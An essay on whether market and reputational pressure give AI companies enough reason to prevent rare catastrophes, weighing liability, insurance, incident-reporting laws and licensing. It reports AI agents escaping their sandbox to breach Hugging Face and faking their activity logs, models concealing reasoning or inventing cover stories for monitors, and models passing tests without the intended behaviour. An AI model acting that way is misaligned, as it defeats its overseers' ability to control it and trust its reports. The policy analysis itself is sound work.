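The estimate for privacy leaks comes from ordinary data breaches. An event study of cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022 found no significant loss overall, but data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion. Cyber incidents at health companies cost an average of 5.2%. Many people tell a chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor, so the loss from leaked conversations might be closer to the health figure. Both averages cover only incidents that became public, and a victim of identity theft can't know which company lost her data unless that company tells her.

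Biased decisions are hard to detect because each person receives only one. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of men and 70% of equally qualified women. A woman who is turned down can't tell whether bias was the reason, and someone would need to compare about 180 decisions for each sex before a gap of that size was two standard errors from zero. The employer, who is the tool's customer, may never make the comparison. Companies failed to warn investors about the risk of AI demeaning or stereotyping groups of people in 85% of incidents before 2024 and in 3% since. But those figures exclude economic harm, such as a lost job or a refused loan.

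Share prices provide little direct evidence on any of these harms. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more exposed to news about a type of AI risk earn different returns. Only misinformation showed a consistent effect, which seemed to reflect news about government policy. Privacy, malicious use, and social and environmental harm showed none. But the test measures exposure to news about AI in general, so investors could still punish a company for its own failure. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), an event study of five financial firms, reports an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents. That fall is many times larger than the usual response to a recall, so it probably has other causes.

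The entry for emotional dependence has better support. Allmendinger and colleagues group it with drivers trusting driver assistance too much, because both involve unsafe reliance on an AI system. Tesla warns investors about accidents involving driver assistance, and had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly don't disclose the equivalent risk from their chatbots. Both groups of victims are customers, so the distinction between customers and third parties can't explain the difference. A Tesla crash, though, is sudden and leaves a wreck, whereas a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot over several months without anyone else noticing.

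## Can fear of a scandal prevent rare disasters?

Most of the failures described so far hurt a few people at a time, and nearly all the companies responsible survived. AI companies also worry about rare high-severity harm, meaning harm that is unlikely in any year but could exceed everything the responsible company owns. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers three kinds, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains:

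- a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, does great damage in a high-stakes setting;
- AI models take over AI research, and their successors become more powerful faster than anyone can make them safe;
- somebody makes chemical or biological weapons with a model's help.

The list isn't exhaustive. A large cyberattack by AI agents on hospitals or power grids could belong on it too.

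The owners of a robotaxi company mostly have more to lose from an accident than the value of the harm it would cause. Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026. Even if a faulty update made every one of them kill somebody on the same day, the harm would come to about $58 billion, using the US transport department's value of roughly $13 million per life. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, and it would surely lose all of that.

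### A company can lose only what it is worth

In law, people or companies are judgment-proof if they can't pay for all the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this affects their behaviour. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way, so the other $70,000 doesn't deter them. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

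Bad publicity can't raise this limit. If lawsuits take everything a company owns, angry customers have nothing left to take away.

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that its models cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance, to 0.05%.

- Society gains 0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost.
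- The company gains 0.05% × $100 billion = $50 million a year, so it declines.

The company would decline even if it were certain that everyone would learn whose fault the disaster was and never forgive it.

The same limit affects what companies choose to build. If a new model would earn the company $400 million a year and carry the same 0.1% risk, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $100 million of that. It will launch the model, even though society is worse off overall unless users get at least another $600 million a year of value from it.

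Shavell finds that the problem is milder when the law makes companies pay only if they were careless. A company that takes the precaution then escapes liability, whereas under a rule that makes it pay regardless of care, the precaution only makes a payment less likely. If lawsuits were the company's only worry, the precaution would now save it $100 million a year instead of $50 million, which is still less than the $300 million it costs. The company would need to be worth more than $300 billion to take the precaution if it had to pay only when careless, and more than $600 billion if it had to pay regardless. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) later examined rules that would make companies hold enough assets or insurance before they start.

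Some AI companies are rich enough to pass either test. Alphabet was worth more than $1 trillion when Bard made its mistake in 2023, so in this example it would have enough to lose. Its size helps less if a subsidiary does the risky work, because victims may be able to collect only from the subsidiary.

A very large company can also do more damage. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a company whose AI agent runs almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They concede that the company's eventual bankruptcy might be "little consolation". They see such concentration of power as a bigger problem than accidents, and they want to spread AI among more companies.

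That would limit the damage from any one company's failure but leave more companies with little to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a fairly obscure company could cause a catastrophe, for example if one of its agents escaped and copied itself. Such a company has few assets and no famous name to protect, so neither courts nor customers could punish it much.

### What does a clean record show?

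Customers can reward a careful company only if they can tell it from a careless one. Waymo's safety record is informative because cars crash often enough for people to measure the rate. A disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance almost never happens, so its absence is little evidence that a company is careful.

If ten AI companies each run a 0.1% risk of disaster every year, the chance that none of them has one in five years is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If all ten take the precaution and halve the risk, the chance is about 97.5%. An observer who first thought the companies equally likely to be careful or careless should, after five years without a disaster, think it 50.6% likely that they were careful.

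Much worse companies would also be hard to spot. If the risk were ten times higher, at 1% a year, there would still be a 60% chance of no disaster. At the 0.1% rate, an observer would have to watch ten companies for about three centuries (3,000 company-years) to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster.

The calculation is just as much of a problem for people who think the danger is high, because we should expect no disasters in fifty company-years whether the risk is 0.1% or zero.

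Klein and Leffler's theory depends on customers eventually discovering poor quality. With a risk this rare, most customers will probably never discover it, and the few who do may learn of it from the disaster.

### Managers who leave and rivals who don't wait

A company's owners might hold their shares for decades, but the manager who decides on the precaution may stay for only four years. If the manager turns it down, the company saves $1.2 billion over those four years and has a 99.6% chance of avoiding a disaster, so the manager will probably look shrewd. If a disaster does happen, the manager can lose only a job, a reputation and some shares, far less than the company loses.

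Competition makes the precaution harder to justify. A rival that skips it can spend the $300 million on more computing power, and customers who can't see the difference in safety will buy the more capable model.

The companies' leaders seem to feel competitive pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. A company that expected the market to reward its restraint would have less need to ask for limits on everyone. But OpenAI might also want limits because they would hold back its rivals, so the proposal doesn't prove that it would lose by holding back alone.

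### Do small failures warn of large ones?

People who trust market pressure can reasonably reply that disasters are usually related to smaller, more frequent accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. If the same carelessness causes all of them, a company that reduces the small accidents will also have fewer large ones, even if it never thinks about disasters.

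This could restore the incentive in the example. Suppose the company also suffers ten small scandals a year that cost it $60 million each, and the $300 million precaution would halve those too. The company now saves $300 million from fewer scandals and $50 million from the lower risk of disaster, so it takes the precaution. But if it can halve the scandals for $20 million in a way that does nothing about the disaster, it will do that instead.

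In a similar case, an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005. BP then paid for a panel chaired by the former US Secretary of State James Baker to investigate safety at all five of its American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people who live nearby. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. BP took those rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and the panel concluded that this gave it false confidence.

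Minor injuries and explosions need different precautions. Handrails and driving rules prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. A refinery has many minor injuries and very few explosions, so almost any overall injury rate mostly measures the minor injuries.

BP did have the right kind of warning. Two other fatal incidents occurred at Texas City in 2004. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* describes a panel consultant's findings that managers had ignored dangerously thin pipes and let equipment tests fall overdue, and that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries. Few of these problems would have made the news, and the public could hardly have punished BP for problems it hadn't heard about.

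The panel also found that BP tended to think short-term, and that frequent changes of refinery manager seemed to have weakened leadership on process safety. It warned that time without a major accident can make a company complacent: "People can forget to be afraid." The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board did, and blamed failings at all levels of the company. The Board wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and adopt new measures of safety performance.

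### BP's second disaster

After the Texas City scandal, BP paid roughly $2 billion to settle claims, and experts explained what was wrong. Then, on 20 April 2010, gas burst from a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Transocean later told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been its best year for safety, and it paid its executives safety bonuses.

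In December 2009, four months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, another Transocean rig narrowly avoided a blowout in the North Sea after its crew missed similar warning signs. A US presidential commission found that the lessons never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew, and thought things might have gone very differently if they had.

The oil spill cost BP more than $60 billion, about a third of what the company had been worth beforehand. BP could pay this, so it was not judgment-proof, but it still failed to prevent the disaster. Its managers may have believed that the risk was small, and a higher penalty does little to deter people who think they will never have to pay it.

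Exxon seems to have learned more from its own disaster than BP did. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon introduced a single safety system for its whole business and became known for enforcing it strictly. BP's refineries may also have improved after Texas City, but the inquiry covered refineries, and the next disaster happened in offshore drilling.

### Which AI failures give a useful warning?

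A small failure is a useful warning if the same fault could have caused a large one and luck prevented it. Waymo's cars driving into closed freeway lanes are a clear example, because the fault that sent a car past some cones could also have sent it into a worker.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is probably another. Its agents got out because the company had not contained or monitored them well enough, and a more capable agent could do far more damage through the same gap. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see this as support for their view that warnings will come early. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. The changes OpenAI made afterwards should also make larger accidents less likely.

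But Kapoor and Narayanan also write that known methods of control, which OpenAI had not used, would have prevented the breach. They admit that in their original essay they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This is a significant change, because they are the best-known advocates of the market argument.

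Many chatbot scandals give no useful warning of a disaster. Google could stop Bard from making mistakes about telescopes without making it any harder for someone to steal a model or use one to plan an attack. A company that trains its chatbot never to insult anybody may prevent most of its embarrassing headlines while barely reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

Some disasters may not be preceded by smaller ones. A model that isn't good enough to help make a biological weapon will give useless answers, which nobody will report as a near miss. Somebody might then make a weapon with the help of the first model that is good enough.

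Models may also get better at hiding their failures. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models inside AI companies have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or inventing a cover story for the people monitoring them. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to pass without doing what the test was meant to check. If a company responds to each scandal by training away the visible misbehaviour, it may end up with a model that misbehaves only when nobody is monitoring it.

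Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests, according to Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If it has, a good score could be as misleading as BP's injury rate. Anthropic thinks severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, but it lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

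### Would fear for the whole industry be enough?

An AI disaster might ruin other companies besides the one that caused it, because governments could shut down every company that makes similar models. The usual precedent is nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American regulators did not approve the construction of another new reactor until 2012. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people feel the effects of nuclear accidents close to home, and that the resulting backlash in many countries is generally thought to have severely limited the technology.

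The accident was only one reason American companies stopped building reactors. Orders had already collapsed by 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were soaring. Most existing plants kept running. The owner of Three Mile Island came close to bankruptcy but survived, and restarted the site's undamaged reactor in 1985. A company that studied this history might expect a disaster to stop its industry from growing but not shut it down.

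Suppose, though, that a disaster would close the whole AI industry, made up of five companies worth $100 billion each. The company considering the $300 million precaution would still count only its own $100 billion. The other four companies' losses give it no extra reason to be careful, and most of the danger to its own business now comes from those companies. Even if all five acted as one, the precaution would save them an average of $250 million a year (0.05% × $500 billion), so they would still turn it down.

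A shared threat gives companies a reason to watch one another. Nine months after Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shows chief executives how their plants compare with others. Many people credit it with making the plants safer. But it had limited power over members that resisted change. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the owner made serious changes only after the government regulator found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant in 1987.

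### Do people at AI companies fear disaster for its own sake?

The company in the example cares only about money, but real companies employ people who would rather not cause a catastrophe and who could die in one. Their fear of a catastrophe isn't limited by how much their employer is worth.

Some AI company employees say openly that they worry about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, posts on LessWrong as evhub. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but says he is very worried about later ones. In September 2026 he publicly quoted a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe. People who only want to protect a brand don't usually say such things about their own product.

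Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and some people want them to stop training new ones. Many of the sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If they are right, the people who are most afraid are not always the ones who make the decisions. The sources are anonymous, though, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

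Sincere fear also does little to restrain companies when they disagree about the danger. The company whose leaders are most optimistic will go first, no matter how frightened the others are. The others may then decide that the world is safer if they keep up.

### What does holding a model back prove?

AI companies sometimes give up speed for safety. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic told Mills it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back again even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to Mills's sources, both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough to release.

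This is good evidence against the view that AI companies will release anything that makes money. Bad publicity may have contributed, since training slowed after several widely reported incidents. But worried employees were also pressing for the slowdown, and a company can have commercial reasons to keep a model private, such as the cost of running it or a wish to stop rivals from copying it.

Withholding a model from customers also removes only some of the danger. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company can still use the model for its own research, so it keeps some of the benefit. Because fewer outsiders will see what the model does, a small scandal becomes less likely, but the chance of a disaster may stay about the same.

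The evaluation group METR has assessed how safe Anthropic's internal models were in July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

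If the reviewers are right, the main protection will shrink with each more capable model. Their review was fairly light, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with AI models taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

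### How likely are these disasters?

Nobody knows whether the true risk is close to 0.1% a year. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we have no such basis for estimating the risk of AI catastrophes, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

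Cotra is far more worried than they are, but she agrees that the science is young. She writes that there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on that risk even a few months ahead. Anthropic describes the risk in words instead of numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Less than a year later, the company rated a similar risk from its July 2026 models as low.

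The example can show how much the uncertainty matters. With the same $300 million precaution, $1 trillion disaster and $100 billion company:

| Yearly chance of disaster without the precaution | Is the precaution worth it for society? | Is it worth it for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06% | No | No |
| Between 0.06% and 0.6% | Yes | No |
| Above 0.6% | Yes | Yes |

The limit on what the company can lose leads to a bad decision only when the chance of disaster is in a middle range. If the chance is tiny, as sceptics believe, the company is right not to pay for the precaution. If it is as high as the most worried researchers believe, shareholders already have enough at stake to want the precaution. The middle range is wide because the disaster would cost ten times what the company is worth.

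But managers will act on the higher figure only if they believe it. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year and they put it at 0.1%, they will turn down a precaution that their shareholders ought to want, and there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster that would reveal the mistake.

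## Which rules could supply the missing incentive?

An AI company may have too little reason to be careful because nobody finds out about the harm it does, because the penalty is small or soon over, or because a disaster would cost more than the company owns. A rule that solves one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, a law that makes a company report its accidents may not make it pay for them.

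### Reporting what outsiders can't see

The oldest reporting rule for AI products covers cars. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current version, which applies to 106 companies. They must report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with self-driving cars must also report many minor crashes, including most that do more than $1,000 of damage.

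Some commenters on the order wanted companies to report near misses and mileage too, and an independent party to check the reports. NHTSA refused, largely because of the extra work. But it estimates that each report takes two hours and that the whole industry spends about 19,000 hours a year on them, which would cost less than $2 million at $100 an hour.

The refusal leaves a large gap in what companies must report. Waymo's cars hit nothing when they drove into closed freeway lanes or passed stopped school buses, so the order didn't require Waymo to report either fault. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, also complained that the revised order does little about companies that fail to report crashes. NHTSA answers that it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and that checking each report first would delay information it needs while the evidence is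 fresh.

California's law covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, makes them tell the state's emergency office about four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
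- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model contributes to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. The breach came closest to fitting the fourth category, since METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The penalty for breaking it is up to $1 million per violation, about as much as OpenAI takes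 in every ten minutes.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Singer and colleagues also want the government to receive fuller information about serious incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends expanding the reporting rules, but the expansion is not yet law.

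*Article 73* of the EU AI Act creates a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has very little to apply to so far because the EU has postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. Those rules are delayed until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as toys, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

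A separate part of the Act already makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That wording could cover a case like Hugging Face.

| Rule | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | Five days, or the following month for minor crashes | The public, with some details removed |
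| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials; from 2027 they will publish anonymous totals |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |

The EU deadlines come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Does reporting punish honest companies?

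When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't prove they had nothing to disclose. Meta later published incidents. By October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A manager at a company that had disclosed less might reasonably decide to stay quiet.

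A legal duty to report faults reduces this problem. When disclosure is voluntary, investors tend to assume that a company wouldn't admit a fault unless it was serious. If every company has to report, investors have less reason to assume that, and a company that stays silent breaks the law.

But a duty to report what you know still penalises companies that look harder. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year. One has good monitoring and finds 80 of them, and the other finds 10. The first will look eight times as dangerous. Crash reports without mileage mislead in a similar way, because the company that drives the most will usually report the most crashes. NHTSA says it didn't design its order for comparing companies, but journalists and customers will compare them anyway.

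SB 53 protects companies by exempting their reports from California's public records law. Customers and investors can't react to reports they never see, so the reports give companies a reason to be safe only if officials act on them.

American aviation has a better compromise. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and other aviation workers, with their names removed. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Serious accidents still get a public investigation. A rule for AI companies could likewise excuse near misses that they report promptly and require that cases in which someone was hurt be published. It could also set the penalty for concealment far above $1 million.

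Someone also has to check whether companies are safe. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research agreed to limit their investigation of the Hugging Face breach to 18 days of events and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An investigator who depends on the company's invitation can't easily insist on a wider scope. California has recently passed laws to create independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, and the Governor's recommendations would make independent testing compulsory.

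### A tax on every recall

Even when people know about a failure, it may not cost the company enough to give it sufficient reason to be safe. Jovanovic proposes a large tax on each recall, combined with a small ongoing subsidy for every company.

In Jovanovic's model, a company's effort equals what it would lose in a recall. Without any reputation to lose, that is only the compensation it pays, c. A tax of T raises its effort to

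x = c + T

The ideal effort is x = p + c, where p is what buyers would pay for an extra unit of quality if they could see it. The government should therefore set T equal to p.

The tax alone would drive good companies out of business, because even a careful company has an occasional recall. The subsidy, S, gives back what a careful company should expect to pay:

S = (recall rate at the ideal effort) × T

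With Jovanovic's estimates for vehicle makers, the tax comes to 55–60% of the average company's value, and the subsidy to between 1% and 2% of it a year. A company worth $10 billion might pay $6 billion at each recall and receive $100 million a year. If it made the ideal effort, it would have a recall about once in 60 years and pay an average of about $100 million a year in tax, which the subsidy would offset. If it made only the effort companies make now, it would have a recall about once in seven years and pay an average of nearly $900 million a year in tax. In the model, the policy cuts recalls by 81–90%.

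The tax also gives a company that has just had a recall a reason to avoid another. The company has little reputation left to lose, but it would still owe the full tax on the next recall.

Nobody could apply this tax literally to AI. Waymo filed two recalls on the same day in November 2026, and a tax of 60% of its value for each would have come to more than the company was worth. The more serious objection is that a company facing a $6 billion tax would try very hard to avoid issuing a recall when it found a fault. The model assumes that every defect becomes public, but with a tax this large, fewer would.

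A government could answer both objections by charging companies for the harm or danger a fault creates instead of for the recall, and charging much more if a company knew about the fault and delayed acting on it. General Motors' $900 million penalty for its late ignition-switch recall is a rough precedent. The government would still need reporting rules to support such a charge.

### Are lawsuits worth what they cost?

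Lawsuits already make companies pay for harm, and the main dispute is over how much safety they add. Polinsky and Shavell think lawsuits add little for widely sold products, because customers and regulators already give companies most of their reason to make those products safe. They also object that lawsuits are expensive, estimating that for every dollar a victim receives, about another dollar goes to lawyers and administration. Companies pass these costs on in their prices, which can put people off buying useful products.

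John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that Polinsky and Shavell's evidence doesn't show that lawsuits add no safety, and that the two had overlooked evidence that lawsuits do add some. They also objected to treating the law purely as a way to reduce accidents. In their view, someone injured by a defective product has a right to hold the maker to account, and an insurance payment doesn't satisfy that right. Polinsky and Shavell answered that if the costs are this high, supporters of lawsuits need good evidence that the benefits are higher, and sceptics don't have to prove lawsuits useless.

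For chatbots, Goldberg and Zipursky's argument is the stronger one. Customers and regulators have put little pressure on chatbot companies, whereas the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths helped bring new protections and public evidence of what went wrong.

The case is weaker for robotaxis, which California actively regulates, but injured pedestrians still need the courts because they were never customers.

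Secret settlements make lawsuits less useful in either industry. Character.AI and Google settled on undisclosed terms, so other companies can't tell how much a similar death would cost them.

### Making a company pay for a disaster before it happens

Ordinary damages can't deter a harm if the damages would exceed what the company is worth, because nobody could collect them. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. Weil calls these cases near misses, although someone must actually have been harmed.

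Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* argues that companies should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It could pay for only $100 billion of the harm, leaving $900 billion uncollectable, or an expected $900 million a year. If the same weakness causes ten smaller cases a year, the court would add $90 million in punitive damages to each.

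Suppose the $300 million precaution, which halves the chance of a disaster, also halves the number of smaller cases. The company then saves $450 million in punitive damages, plus the $50 million it was already saving because its own business is less likely to fail. The total is $500 million, which equals what the lower risk of disaster is worth to society, so the company takes the precaution.

A problem arises if the company can spend $20 million to prevent all ten smaller cases without reducing the risk of disaster. It would save the full $900 million in punitive damages, and there would be no smaller cases to warn of the disaster. Weil admits the problem in a reply to readers and would restrict the damages to cases where the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right test, but a court would have to judge what an AI company's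 engineers could have done, and the company would know far more about that than the judge.

Rare warnings are a problem too. If a revealing case comes up only once in ten years, the damages have to be $9 billion. If it comes up once in 120 years, they have to be $108 billion, which is more than the company is worth, so the proposal meets the same limit it was meant to avoid. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability deals poorly with uninsurable risks that give no warning, and that a court couldn't make a leading developer pay for pushing its rivals into a race.

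American law would also have to change. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles, which are that victims generally have to prove negligence and that courts greatly limit punitive damages. Weil wants developers to pay for harm even if they were careful. The law already has such a rule for keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, and an essay in Noema compares advanced AI to these activities. The limits on punitive damages may be harder to change. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case. An award of $90 million on top of compensation for a $1 million injury would therefore be very hard to defend in court.

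A jury would also need to estimate the chance of disaster, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the chance is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the damages should be a tenth as large. But nearly every rule meant to prevent catastrophes has this problem, because a regulator deciding how much testing to require must make the same estimate. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against treating liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives. A supporting role for liability seems more realistic, given how much the proposal requires of courts.

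### Will anyone insure an AI company?

An insurer that has to pay for disasters has its own reason to check a company's precautions. If the company in the example had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, a fair premium would be at least $1 billion a year. The precaution would halve the premium, and managers would see the saving in next year's accounts. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises a talk in which Weil proposes making developers carry more insurance as their models gain more dangerous capabilities.

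Insurers, however, have been moving away from covering AI. *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can cope with one large loss at one company, but they worry more about a single faulty model causing thousands of losses at once. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought that figure was too high.

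So compulsory insurance for the full harm would amount to a ban. Some people would accept that because they think nobody should take a risk that no insurer will cover. But insurers also avoid risks simply because they have no data on them.

Nuclear power shows one way to supply the missing incentive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American reactor must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. The pool comes to roughly $16 billion, and beyond that Congress decides who pays. The pool would not cover the worst accidents, and critics call the limit on owners' liability a subsidy. But the scheme does make insurers inspect the plants, and it gives each owner a financial stake in the safety of other owners' reactors.

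### Stopping a model in advance

A regulator that can refuse permission can act before harm occurs, so it doesn't have to rely on collecting a trillion dollars afterwards. California's DMV could take Waymo off the freeways before anyone was hurt because Waymo needed a permit, but developers of AI models don't need any similar permission.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for some powers of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

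Caution costs a company money largely because it loses business to rivals that go ahead. Neither damages nor insurance can solve this problem, but the waiting period addresses it by making every developer wait. However, this works only for developers under the same law, so Chinese companies could still go ahead.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. The charge is plausible, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can, and a delay benefits whoever is ahead. Lawmakers can limit this by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

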